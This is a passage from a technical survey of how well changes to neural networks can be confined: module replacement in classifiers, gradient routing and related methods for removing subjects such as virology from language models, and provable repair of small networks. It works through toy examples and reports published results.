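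If the combined classifier stores each shared weight only once, as MODA's does when its modules come from the same network, a developer who adjusts a shared early weight to improve truck recognition also changes the cat module. Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021), in *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, even train their modules to share as many weights as possible, because this makes the combined network smaller. If the developer gives each module its own copy of the weights, replacing one module cannot alter another's scores, no matter how many of the same weights the modules use.

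A developer who already has a conventional classifier would have to replace the whole model with a newly trained one, and regression-test it, before benefiting from MODA's training objective.

### The truck module and the cat image

In this invented example, each module has its own weights and a developer replaces only the truck module.

| Image | Cat score | Dog score | Old truck score | New truck score | Old answer | New answer |
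| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.1 | Cat | Truck |
| Dog | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 | Dog | Dog |
| Truck, from the side | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.0 | Dog | Truck |
| Truck, from behind | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | Truck | Dog |

The new module corrects the side view of the truck but makes the system misclassify the cat. The cat module has not changed and still gives 2.0, but the system chooses the class whose module gives the highest score. Modules with independent weights can therefore still interfere with one another's decisions, even when each is good individually. In Kingetsu and colleagues' smallest network for handwritten digits, each module was about 99% accurate at recognising its own digit, while the ten together were 96.47% accurate.

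Replacing a module does bound the impact in a weaker sense. For an image x, let a(x) be the old truck score, b(x) the new one, and m(x) the highest score from any other module. Ignoring ties, the old system answers "truck" when a(x) > m(x), and the new one does so when b(x) > m(x). The answer can change in only two ways:

- if a(x) < m(x) < b(x), it changes from another class to "truck"
- if b(x) < m(x) < a(x), it changes from "truck" to the highest-scoring other class

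If only the "truck" score changes and the class with the highest score wins, any changed answer must change to or from "truck". For example, an image classified as "cat" can change to "truck" but not to "dog". This holds for all possible images, so it doesn't need to be tested.

The bound reduces the work of regression testing. If the developer has stored m(x) and a(x) for each test image, they need to run only the new truck module to find every changed answer. They still have to run it on every image, including images of cats, because any image could receive a high truck score. The bound therefore doesn't show that the other nine classes are unaffected.

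Replacing one class's score doesn't require splitting the network. A developer could keep the old classifier whole, run a separate truck detector beside it and substitute the detector's score for the classifier's truck score. Qi and colleagues patch weak classifiers in roughly this way, using a module from a stronger model as the detector. Small modules need less computation, but they don't reduce the set of images whose classification can change.

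Removing a module gives a tighter bound, because only images that the old system assigned to that class can change label. Pan and Rajan discuss a case in which Google's photo app labelled a Black woman as a gorilla, and Google responded by suppressing that label and related ones. Removing a gorilla module would guarantee that the label never appears, but so would suppressing that output in an undivided network.

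Pan and Rajan recreated the case with a 202-class network and tried replacing the gorilla module, removing it, or checking its answers with other modules. Overall accuracy was 26.6% originally and between 24.0% and 27.2% afterwards. They conclude that replacing and reusing modules can solve the problem. But they report only overall accuracy, not how often the network labelled a person as a gorilla before and after the change.

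### What happened when researchers replaced modules

Pan and Rajan also ran 30 trials in which they replaced a module with one for the same class from a more accurate network. Accuracy over all classes rose by 0.7% on average but fell in six trials. Imtiaz and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 7.16% when they replaced modules in recurrent networks.

Ngo and colleagues provide the most informative results because they report the replaced class and the other classes separately. They improved LeNet-5, a small, old image network, with modules from VGG16 or ResNet18. CNNSplitter replaces the old score with the new module's output. MODA then passes all the scores through an extra layer, which it trains for a few rounds to make them comparable. The table shows percentage-point changes in accuracy for an undertrained LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10 with modules from VGG16.

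| Replaced class | CNNSplitter, that class | CNNSplitter, other classes | MODA, that class | MODA, other classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airplane | +10.0 | −0.8 | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Automobile | −8.2 | +3.3 | +17.5 | +6.8 |
| Bird | −6.0 | +5.0 | +16.7 | +6.8 |
| Cat | −5.9 | +5.1 | +10.2 | +5.6 |
| Deer | −4.6 | +3.5 | +24.0 | +10.2 |

The CNNSplitter results are what one would expect when modules compete on scores. If the new automobile module gives lower scores than the old one, its score is the highest less often, so the system recognises fewer automobiles and mislabels fewer other images as automobiles. The new airplane module seems to do the reverse. Ngo and colleagues made 20 such replacements on CIFAR-10 with CNNSplitter. Accuracy on the other classes fell in only two, which also had the largest gains for the replaced class.

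In all 20 of MODA's CIFAR-10 trials, the extra layer improved accuracy on the replaced class. But when the developer replaced the deer module, accuracy on the other nine classes also rose by about ten points. The new deer module alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain. The extra layer computes new scores from all the old ones, so it can also correct errors between cats and dogs, or introduce them. There is therefore no longer a guarantee that an image classified as a cat won't be classified as a dog after the replacement.

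Accuracy on the other classes changed in all 80 trials across both methods and two datasets. Most changes were improvements, and the largest drop with MODA was 0.69 points. But these figures are averages over nine classes and don't count negative flips.

### Rules for combining the scores

Scores from different networks aren't directly comparable. Qi and colleagues call comparing a replacement module's score with the old network's scores "problematic", because the two models may have learned from different data. Calibrating the scores as probabilities could make them comparable, so that 80% of images with a truck score of 0.8 should be trucks. That would probably prevent many errors like the one in the example, but one in five of those images would still not be a truck, and some of them could be cats that the old system recognised. Calibration, like a test result, holds only for the kind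 of images it was based on.

If the developer calibrates only the new truck score, every input whose answer changes switches either to or from "truck". MODA's layer improves accuracy but loses this guarantee.

A limit on how much the truck score can rise would protect individual images, as the margin did in the two-unit network. The old truck score for the cat image was 1.6 below the cat score, so a proof that the truck score never rises by more than 1.5 would guarantee that it stays below. However, the limit would also apply to images of trucks, where the new module is supposed to score higher, and it would rule out the rise of 2.4 that corrected the side view. A limit for all images except those of trucks would avoid this, but nobody can define exactly which images show trucks.

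Letting the system abstain gives a stronger guarantee. Each module accepts an image if its score exceeds a fixed threshold, and the system outputs a class only if exactly one module accepts. With a threshold of 1.9, the old system labels the first image a cat. After the replacement, both the cat and truck modules accept the image, so the system abstains.

Under this rule, replacing the truck module can never turn a correct answer of "cat" into a wrong label. The cat module's decision stays the same, so the new answer is either "cat" or a refusal. New wrong labels can appear only on images that the old system refused to classify. The drawback is more refusals, which the surrounding system needs a safe way to handle. An automated car, for example, can't ignore an object because two modules accept it.

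The combination rules in these studies don't allow the classifier to refuse to answer. Kingetsu and colleagues choose the most confident module, while Qi and colleagues and Lee and colleagues choose the highest score. Their experiments therefore don't show how many refusals the stricter rule would cause. Ngo and colleagues did test a form of calibration, but they measured its effect on accuracy, not whether it kept old answers the same.

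### Language models and larger networks

Lee and colleagues also applied their test to BERT-small, a language model they trained to sort texts into categories. On DBPedia-14, which has 14 categories, the combined modules disagreed with the original on 5.2% of the most uncertain inputs, and no two modules overlapped by more than 36%. The split passed, although one module disagreed on about half of its own uncertain inputs. On AG News, which has four categories, disagreement was 21.3%, so the split failed.

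Lee and colleagues conclude that language models largely keep their behaviour when split, but they base this on two tasks, and splitting succeeded in only one. The two datasets differ in subject, vocabulary and number of categories, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which difference mattered.

The networks in all this work are small. The versions of VGG16, ResNet18 and MobileNet that Ngo and colleagues used for small images have between 3.3 and 34 million weights, and their largest network has 134.7 million, less than 2% as many as the 8-billion-weight Llama models in the editing experiments. Those Llama models are also small by current standards.

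Besides their size, language models are hard to split by class because their classes are tokens. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000 entries, so the equivalent of a class module would be a module for each token. A changed requirement usually concerns a fact, a subject or a behavior, all of which involve many tokens. It makes more sense to reserve parameters for one body of knowledge during training.

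## Confining a body of knowledge to removable parameters during training

Sometimes the new requirement is that a model must no longer know a subject. Knowledge of how to make vaccines overlaps with knowledge of how to make biological weapons, so a company might want to release a model that knows no virology. Editing facts one at a time doesn't help, because nobody can list every fact in virology. Cutting modules from an already trained model is unlikely to work well either, since the modules cut from a trained classifier overlapped heavily.

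The usual way to remove a subject from a model is data filtering, which means training a new model on data without that subject. This takes as much compute as the first training run and replaces every weight, so the developer has to retest everything. Researchers have therefore tried to control during training which parameters store a subject, so that if a later requirement calls for its removal, the developer can delete those parameters and leave the others unchanged.

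### How gradient routing works

In ordinary training, the procedure moves all the weights in the direction that each example's gradient gives, so any example can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restrict which weights an example can change:

1. The developer reserves some units of the network for the subject and labels the training data that belong to it.
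2. The network processes each example as usual, with all its units.
3. On the way back, the procedure multiplies the gradients by a mask. For labelled data, the mask is 1 for the reserved units and 0 elsewhere in the chosen layers, so only the reserved units learn there.
4. After training, the developer deletes the reserved units and may briefly train the rest to repair the damage.

In a toy model with output a · x + b · x, both weights start at 0 and the developer reserves b for biology. A biology example has x = 1 and the right answer 1. Without the mask, one training step with squared error and a learning rate of 0.25 raises both weights to 0.5, so deleting b would leave half the answer. If the mask blocks updates to a, repeated steps bring b close to 1 while a stays at 0, and deleting b removes the whole answer.

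Suppose the model is trained on a biology example that nobody labelled. Because b already gives nearly the right answer, the error is close to 0 and a hardly changes. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It is their main argument for preferring the method to data filtering, where the model learns normally from every document the filter misses.

Absorption can also capture knowledge the developer wants to keep. If an unlabelled medical example has the same x and answer, the model relies on b for that too, so deleting b removes the medical answer. Training a on medicine with b switched off would preserve that answer, but a would then give the biology answer as well. When two subjects depend on exactly the same knowledge, no mask can remove one and keep the other. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and claim only that their method may achieve a better balance.

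In one experiment, researchers allowed a language model to use only one of its internal dimensions, across 13 layers, to learn to predict the word "California". After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida, although the researchers had not restricted any of those words to it. A developer who deletes a region reserved for labelled knowledge may therefore also delete knowledge that was not labelled.

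The team also tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion weights by routing 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units initially harmed general web text more than virology text, raising the loss (the error in predicting the next token) by 1.94 and 1.69 respectively. After brief retraining on general text and a few training steps on two virology documents, the increase was 0.03 on general text and 0.18 on virology text. The removal therefore became selective only after further training, which could itself change other behaviour.

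### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., December 2025) presents a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM). The original method blocks the error signal at the outputs of units in a few layers. This also deprives earlier layers of the signal, and some weights outside the reserved region still learn from the subject. SGTM calculates every gradient normally, then sets the unwanted ones to zero in all layers just before the update. It also switches off the reserved parameters while training on part of the other data, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.

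| Label | Reserved parameters while the network predicts | Parameters that learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The subject to be removed | On | Reserved ones only |
| Confidently another subject | Off | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | On | All |

The table implies that if every example had one of the first two labels and training used plain gradient descent, deleting the reserved parameters would leave exactly the network that the remaining data alone would have produced. This is because the subject's data would never change the unreserved parameters, and the reserved parameters would not affect how the others learned from the remaining data.

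The result would then be the same as data filtering, including its weakness. The unreserved parameters would learn directly from a biology passage mislabelled as history. SGTM's protection against missed documents comes from the unlabelled data, on which all the parameters learn together, and the proof no longer applies to those data.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. They took the labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier, which assigned 3.7% of the text to biology, and treated 90% of the other text as unlabelled. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology.

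They compared the result with two models trained on filtered data. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict one also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. They expressed each model's loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model trained on all the data would need 38% less computation to reach the same loss.

| Test articles | SGTM after deletion | Weak filter | Strict filter |
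| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography and history | 5% | −10% | −15% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter. The filtered models have negative penalties on general subjects because they used the saved computation to train on more general text. SGTM made learning those subjects slightly less efficient, by 5% according to one part of the paper and 6% according to another.

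The middle row matters most for impact analysis. The penalty on neighbouring subjects was 7% when only the biology articles were removed, and more than five times as large with SGTM. Some of the difference is probably biology contained in medical articles, which the developer wanted to remove, and some may be medical knowledge that should have stayed. An average loss over whole articles can't separate the two. It also doesn't show which medical questions the model now gets wrong, and Shilov and colleagues caution that loss may not reflect performance on actual tasks.

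*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) uses SGTM to train models that keep biology separate from other subjects, and then studies unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a finished model.

### Missing labels

To test the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, leaving some of the Spanish text unlabelled, and then removed Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model after deletion predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, 0.7% of the information in the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. With data filtering, the figure would be 100% by definition.

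The leak stayed below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it was smaller in larger models. But the models had only 8 to 64 million weights, so the trend may not continue at the size of current language models. Spanish is also easier to separate from English than biology is from medicine, because the languages share fewer words than the subjects do.

This protection makes the model worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model finished training with about the same loss on English as a filtered model had reached after 80% of its training. If all the Spanish had been labelled, filtering would have removed it just as well and left the model better at English.

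### Keeping the subject until someone asks for its removal

A developer preparing for a requirement that isn't yet in force still wants a model that knows the subject, but SGTM's standard settings don't provide one. Before the reserved parameters were deleted, the Wikipedia model had an 85% compute penalty on biology, because those few parameters had to learn nearly all of it.

Shilov and colleagues also tried looser settings, with four times as many reserved MLP units and some shared weights that biology text could update. The penalty on biology was 30% before deletion and 88% after. These settings make the model more useful before deletion, but the removal is less complete.

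*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects with a method called GRAM, which adds a small module for each subject to every MLP block. Virology text, for example, always updates the virology module and updates the shared parameters with a probability the developer chooses. A higher probability helps the model learn the subject but leaves more knowledge of it in the model after the module is deleted. On general text, GRAM sometimes switches on a random module, which trains the model to perform well with or without it.

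The first test of GRAM used children's stories with four removable topics. The model's general performance matched that of an ordinary model 94% of the way through training, compared with 96% for data filtering. After the removal of one topic, stories about deadlines, the model still did as well on that topic as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training, compared with 65% for filtering. Neither method can make a model ignorant of this topic, because a model that has never seen a story about a deadline still learns most of what it needs from other stories.

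In later experiments, the removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM's results remained close to those of data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. A single GRAM training run can produce models with every combination of subjects, whereas filtering requires a new run for each combination.

### Moving a subject into new experts

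These methods need the developer to choose the subject before training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) instead starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The REX method first finds the experts that the router chooses more often for text on the target subject than for general text. It copies eight of them in each layer and weakens the originals. During further training, text on the target subject updates only the copied experts, while general text runs without the copies and updates only the original experts. Both kinds of text update the routers, and extra terms in the objective steer text on the target subject towards the copies. The developer then deletes the copies.

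Much of the knowledge of the subject remains in the other parameters, so REX also applies an existing unlearning method, RMU, which disrupts the model's internal vectors for text on the subject and is meant to preserve those for general text. The table shows results for biology in three models with public weights. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that someone could misuse, and guessing scores 25% on it. MMLU is a broad test of academic subjects.

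| Model and test | Original | Copies deleted | Deleted, then cleaned up | Clean-up alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5, WMDP-Bio | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.5, MMLU | 82.4% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 81.8% |
| Intern-S2, WMDP-Bio | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 33.3% |
| Intern-S2, MMLU | 85.0% | 82.3% | 81.0% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 4, WMDP-Bio | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 48.5% |
| Gemma 4, MMLU | 74.3% | 72.1% | 68.7% | 72.2% |

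The copies hold knowledge of the subject. Deleting eight random original experts per layer from Intern-S2 instead of the copies barely changed the WMDP-Bio score. But deleting the copies alone left all three models far above chance, and the clean-up alters weights that the model also uses for other subjects, so the final model differs from the original by more than its missing parts.

The average MMLU score fell by about four to six points, but the loss was much larger in subjects close to the target knowledge. Jin and colleagues separated the ten biology and health subjects from the others, and did the same with four computer science subjects when they removed cybersecurity knowledge.

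| Subject removed and model | Neighbouring subjects, before → after | Other subjects, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 86.9% → 66.9% | 81.7% → 79.0% |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 88.7% → 68.2% | 84.4% → 83.2% |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 81.5% → 59.8% | 73.1% → 70.3% |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 81.8% → 58.5% | 82.5% → 81.4% |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 87.4% → 72.1% | 85.0% → 84.4% |
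| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 69.7% → 47.3% | 74.5% → 72.7% |

Intern-S2 scored 85.8% on neighbouring biology and health subjects after the clean-up alone, and 68.2% after the full method. The two results differed by less than four points on WMDP-Bio. On these scores alone, a developer who needs the model for medicine would choose the clean-up. However, removed knowledge may be recoverable, and Jin and colleagues favour deletion because less of it returned after later training.

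Removing one subject can also harm a model's performance on distant ones. Removing cybersecurity from Gemma 4 lowered its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 71.4% to 53.6%. Later fine-tuning recovered most of the loss, but a developer who tested only computing after the removal would have missed the drop.

### Experts trained on separate data

A requirement may be to remove data instead of a subject, as when a newspaper withdraws permission to use its archive. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed the mixture-of-experts model in *FlexOlmo* for this situation. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on public text, then separately trained seven experts on news, code, mathematics and other collections. They trained each expert alongside a frozen copy of the public model so that it would work with the shared parts without changing them. The router has a separate row of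 weights for each expert, so a developer can add or leave out an expert together with its row.

Training on the news archive never updates any other expert or the public model, so leaving out the news expert removes the archive's influence completely, and no test is needed to establish this. Shi and colleagues also describe an optional step that tunes all the router rows together on public text chosen to resemble the private collections. That choice could carry a slight influence from the archive into the remaining rows, so the guarantee holds strictly only for the version without this step. That version averaged 51.3 across the benchmarks, compared with 52.4 for the tuned one.

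Removing the data doesn't remove the ability, though. The public model, trained without documents classified as news, still scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model. Leaving out the news expert lowered the news score and had little effect on other tasks. Doing so would satisfy a newspaper that wanted its archive removed, but not a requirement that the model be unable to write news.

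### What the developer can claim about other behaviour

With reserved parameters, the developer knows in advance which parameters a change will modify. Reserving them also creates a trace link from one part of the training data to one part of the weights, which Aravantinos and Diehl could not find in an ordinary network. The link is exact in FlexOlmo but approximate in SGTM and GRAM, because some of their data update both the reserved and the shared parameters.

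The link doesn't show which answers depend on the deleted weights. In a mixture-of-experts model whose router divides the routing weight only among the experts it selects, an engineer could skip a test if no token of its input selects a deleted expert in any layer, because deletion then leaves the output exactly the same. Few inputs are likely to qualify, since Intern-S2's router still gave the biology experts 20.2% of the routing weight on general text before deletion. The rule also covers only the deletion, since relocation and clean-up change other weights.

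The developer can therefore measure how much removing a module harms performance on neighbouring subjects, but has no proof that the harm stays below a limit. Planning ahead lets the developer measure it before the requirement arrives, by running the test set with the module on and off and comparing the answers one by one. Four removable subjects give 16 possible models, which is few enough to test, but twenty give more than a million, as in the product lines that Murphy and colleagues studied. Testing each module on its own doesn't show how the model behaves when several are missing.

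The preparation also covers only the subjects and boundaries that developers chose before training. A developer who reserved parameters for biology can't use them to remove only the knowledge of dangerous viruses. REX could target that narrower subject later in a mixture-of-experts model, but this would require further training, and the shared weights would already have learned from data on that subject.

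## Repairing a network with a proof of where it changes

Provable repair takes a trained network and a requirement on some of its inputs, and computes an altered network that is proven to meet the requirement. Reserving parameters for a subject gives no such proof about the altered network's answers, but provable repair has mostly been applied to much smaller networks.

The requirement consists of a set P of inputs and a set Q of allowed outputs. P can be a list of single inputs or a polytope, a region with flat faces such as a box. The repaired network g must satisfy

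g(x) ∈ Q for every x in P

A polytope contains infinitely many inputs, so testing alone cannot establish this. But the condition does not limit what happens outside P, where impact analysis is most needed.

### The smallest change in weights

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, turn repair into a linear program, which means minimising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves very large problems of this type. The two-unit network shows how it works:

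f(x) = a · max(0, x) + b · max(0, x − 1), with a = 1 and b = −2

The output at x = 3 is 3a + 2b = −1, and the requirement is again that it be at least 0. If the developer changes only the output weights, by Δa and Δb, the requirement becomes

3Δa + 2Δb ≥ 1

Each unit of change to a raises the output by 3, compared with 2 for b, so the smallest total change is Δa = 1/3. This alters the output on more inputs than Δb = 1/2 does, so the smallest change in weights does not produce the smallest change in behaviour.

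Sotoudeh and Thakur minimise the change in weights because this helps preserve other behaviour, but a developer can protect an old requirement more directly by adding it to the program. For example, the older requirement that f(4) be at most −1 adds the condition 4Δa + 3Δb ≤ 1.

| What the developer asks for | Δa | Δb | Total weight change | Changed inputs | Largest change in output, up to x = 4 |
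| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest total weight change | 1/3 | 0 | 0.33 | All above 0 | 1.33 |
| Smallest maximum change to any one weight | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0.40 | All above 0 | 1.40 |
| Change to b only | 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | All above 1 | 1.50 |
| Smallest total weight change that also keeps f(4) ≤ −1 | 1 | −1 | 2.00 | All above 0 | 1.00 |

The repair that keeps the old requirement changes the weights six times as much as the repair with the least weight change, but it has the smallest maximum effect on the output. Changing only b affects the fewest inputs but has the largest maximum effect. The total weight change therefore doesn't predict how many inputs a repair affects or how large its maximum effect is.

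### Separating activation from value

Output weights are easy to change because the output depends on them linearly. Suppose the developer instead changes the weight w inside the second unit, which computes max(0, wx − 1) with w = 1. Lowering w reduces the unit's output at x = 3, but also moves the point where the unit switches on from 1 to 1/w. In a deep network, one such change can switch many later units on or off, and an exact solver may have to consider a huge number of on/off combinations. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that an earlier exact method could repair only three inputs of an aircraft network after running for a few days.

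They avoid the problem by giving the network two copies of its weights. The activation channel keeps the old weights and determines which units are on. The value channel computes the output, and each of its units passes on its value whenever the matching unit in the activation channel is on, even if that value is negative. The two copies are identical before the repair, so the output matches the original network's. The developer then changes one layer of the value channel. This doesn't switch any unit on or off, so the output depends linearly on the change, and a linear program can find the smallest one.

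In the example, the second unit stays on for every x above 1. The output at x = 3 is then −1 − 6Δw, and the smallest repair is Δw = −1/6. With this repair, the unit passes on 5/6 − 1 = −1/6 just above x = 1. This is multiplied by −2 and adds 1/3 to the output, so the output jumps from 1 to 4/3 at x = 1. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) criticises the method for creating such jumps and for not confining its side effects.

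Keeping the activation channel fixed also makes it possible to repair whole regions. The borders of the linear regions don't move, and a linear function on a polytope takes its highest and lowest values at the corners. To guarantee f(x) ≥ 0 for all x from 0.5 to 3, the program only needs conditions at 0.5, 1 and 3, with two at 1, one for each side, because the function may jump there. It then either finds the smallest repair in the chosen layer or proves that no change to that layer's value weights will work. The method requires computing all the linear regions that P crosses, which Sotoudeh and Thakur could do only for lines and two-dimensional slices of the input space.

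### A patch for one linear region

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves all the old weights alone and adds a small network whose output is added to the old one:

1. It finds the linear region A that contains the faulty input and describes it by inequalities aᵢ · x ≤ bᵢ.
2. A linear program finds a linear function p(x) that corrects the output in A, keeping the largest value of |p(x)| there as small as possible.
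3. A support network outputs 1 throughout A and falls to 0 just outside it. A number γ sets how steeply it falls.
4. The patch combines the two, so that it adds p(x) inside A and nothing where the support network outputs 0.

For x = 3 in the two-unit network, A is the range from 1 to 4. The correction must be at least 1 at x = 3, and the correction with the smallest maximum is p(x) = 1 everywhere in A. With γ = 10, the patch fades out between x = 1 and x = 0.9.

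| x | Old output | Repaired output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 |

The patch changes slightly more inputs than the edit to b, but changes the output by at most 1 instead of 1.5. REASSURE keeps the network continuous, so the patch has to fade out over a narrow band of inputs. A larger γ makes this band narrower, but the output still reaches 2 at x = 1.

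Fu and Li prove that there is a threshold Γ such that, whenever γ ≥ Γ, linear regions that don't touch A keep exactly their old output, and any neighbouring region that already met the repaired requirement still meets it, although its outputs near the border may change. They also prove that, for large enough γ, no other repair that meets the requirement and stays linear on A has a smaller maximum change in output.

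The theorems don't give a value for Γ, and Fu and Li leave finding one to future work. The construction itself gives a bound for any positive γ, however. The patch is zero wherever an input exceeds at least one of the region's inequalities by 1/γ or more, so all changed inputs lie in

S = {x : aᵢ · x ≤ bᵢ + 1/γ for every i}

This is bounded impact, and an engineer can use it for regression scoping by checking each stored test input against the inequalities. For a single input this saves little, since running the new network takes about as much work. It helps more with tests that take more work to rerun, such as simulated flights. If none of the inputs recorded during a simulated flight lies in S, the repaired network would have given the same advice throughout, and the engineer can keep the old result.

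The guarantee for neighbouring regions covers only the requirement being repaired. Suppose an older requirement caps the output at 1 for x from 0 to 1. The old network met it, but the patched one breaks it for x between about 0.91 and 1. Increasing γ shrinks this range but doesn't remove it. The engineer therefore has to recheck all other requirements both inside A and in the band around A.

Several repairs at once can also conflict. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, describe cases in which REASSURE returns a network that fails its requirements, although Fu and Li's title describes the repair as sound. One case occurs when faulty inputs in the same linear region need outputs that no single linear function can give, a conflict that they report the tool doesn't detect. Requiring f(2) ≤ 0, f(3) ≥ 0 and f(4) ≤ −1 in the two-unit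 network would create such a conflict. They also point out that two adjacent regions with different requirements can both fail on their common border. A developer who makes several repairs should verify the finished network separately.

### Keeping the architecture

Tao and colleagues' method, APRNN, changes the weights of one layer and the biases (constants added inside the units) of that layer and later ones, without adding a second channel or a patch. When repairing regions, it can first adjust earlier layers too. It keeps the problem linear by requiring each unit to be either on at every corner of P or off at every corner. The repaired network is then linear on all of P, so if it meets the requirement at the corners, it meets it throughout P.

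This removes the need to list linear regions, but it can force changes that aren't needed to meet the requirement. To guarantee f(x) ≥ 0 from 0.5 to 3, APRNN would have to move the second unit's threshold out of that range, for example to 3. That alone would raise the output at x = 2 from 0 to 2, although 0 was already acceptable. A later step could reduce the increase by adjusting the output weights. The extra conditions also exclude some valid repairs, so one may exist even if APRNN finds none.

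APRNN offers no guarantee outside P. To limit side effects, it minimises the changes in the weights and in the outputs at the corners of P. Developers measure the remaining side effects by testing.

### Results for aircraft collision avoidance

Collision avoidance suits these methods because its networks are small and have few inputs. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, uses networks that take five numbers describing the aircraft and an intruder and choose one of five instructions. All the ACAS Xu experiments below use one network, which has 13,350 weights and violates known safety properties.

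Sotoudeh and Thakur took 21 seconds to repair the network on ten two-dimensional slices of its input space. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 sampled violations elsewhere. It broke none of the 5,466 sampled inputs that the network had already handled correctly, while fine-tuning broke 650 of them. The program proved that the last layer was the only single layer where the repair was possible.

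Fu and Li used a simpler collision-avoidance network with three inputs and about 3,000 weights. REASSURE repaired 87 faulty linear regions in about 2.5 seconds, and training accuracy went from 97.9% to 97.8%. When Fu and Li applied Sotoudeh and Thakur's method to the same regions, accuracy fell to 85.6%. REASSURE's patches averaged 66 parameters each, or about 5,700 in total, nearly twice as many as the original network.

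Tao and colleagues first used APRNN on 24 five-dimensional boxes that contained violations of the safety properties. The repair took 56 seconds and also corrected all 169,625 sampled violations outside the boxes. But the repaired network violated the properties on 0.60%, or roughly 1.7 million, of about 284 million sampled inputs where the old network had satisfied them. The proof covered only the boxes, and these new violations were outside them.

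They then covered the whole valid input space with 27,600 small polytopes and repaired the network on all of them together in 102 seconds. The repaired network provably satisfies all five safety properties that apply to it, for every valid input. It may still give different advice where the properties allow more than one answer.

### Results for image networks

Tao and colleagues compared the methods on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They repaired it for 100 foggy images, then tested it on 10,000 clear digits and 9,000 other foggy ones. They also tried a lookup table that stores the 100 images with their correct labels and overrides the network when one of those images appears.

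| Method | Accuracy lost on clear digits | Accuracy gained on other foggy digits | Repair time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | 2.13 points | 23.34 points | 187 seconds |
| REASSURE | 0 | 0 | 490 seconds |
| APRNN | 1.28 points | 31.53 points | 5 seconds |
| Lookup table | 0 | 0 | Under 1 second |

By these measures, REASSURE did no better than the lookup table. Each image has 784 pixels, and a linear region in that many dimensions apparently contains almost no other real images. Fu and Li's own results are consistent with this. They repaired 100 misclassified digits from a standard test set of 10,000, and accuracy on that set rose from 98.0% to 99.0%, exactly the gain expected from correcting those 100 digits.

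The patches were also far larger than in the aircraft network. Each patch added 164,851 parameters to a network that had 89,610. When Tao and colleagues used REASSURE to repair 500 linear regions in a somewhat larger network, the network grew from about 150,000 parameters to 318 million and took a minute to classify one image on a graphics card.

REASSURE therefore gives the best bound on side effects but the least useful repair for foggy digits. The other two methods extend the correction to similar images, but they can change the network's output on any input. A developer who wants the network to classify foggy digits correctly needs its output to change on images outside the repair set, and must then test to separate the wanted changes from the regressions.

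The same trade-off appears in larger networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, which has 727,626 weights, for 752 photographs that image classifiers often misclassify. With the best choice of layer, the repair took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 points, compared with 13 to 15 points for fine-tuning.

Tao and colleagues used APRNN to repair ResNet152 and VGG19, which have 60.2 million and 143.7 million weights. Each repair guaranteed the right label for 50 photographs and took about half an hour to an hour. Accuracy on 50,000 ordinary photographs fell by between 0.02 and 1.33 points. A drop of 1.33 points is a net increase of about 665 errors, compared with 50 guaranteed corrections, and the number of negative flips could be higher than 665 because some photographs may have gone from wrong to right.

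### How large a network these methods can handle

The difficulty of a repair depends on what it covers as well as on the number of weights. The ResNet152 and VGG19 repairs covered single images, and covering a region around an image is much harder. If each of 784 pixels may vary slightly, the region is a box with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, too many for APRNN to list.

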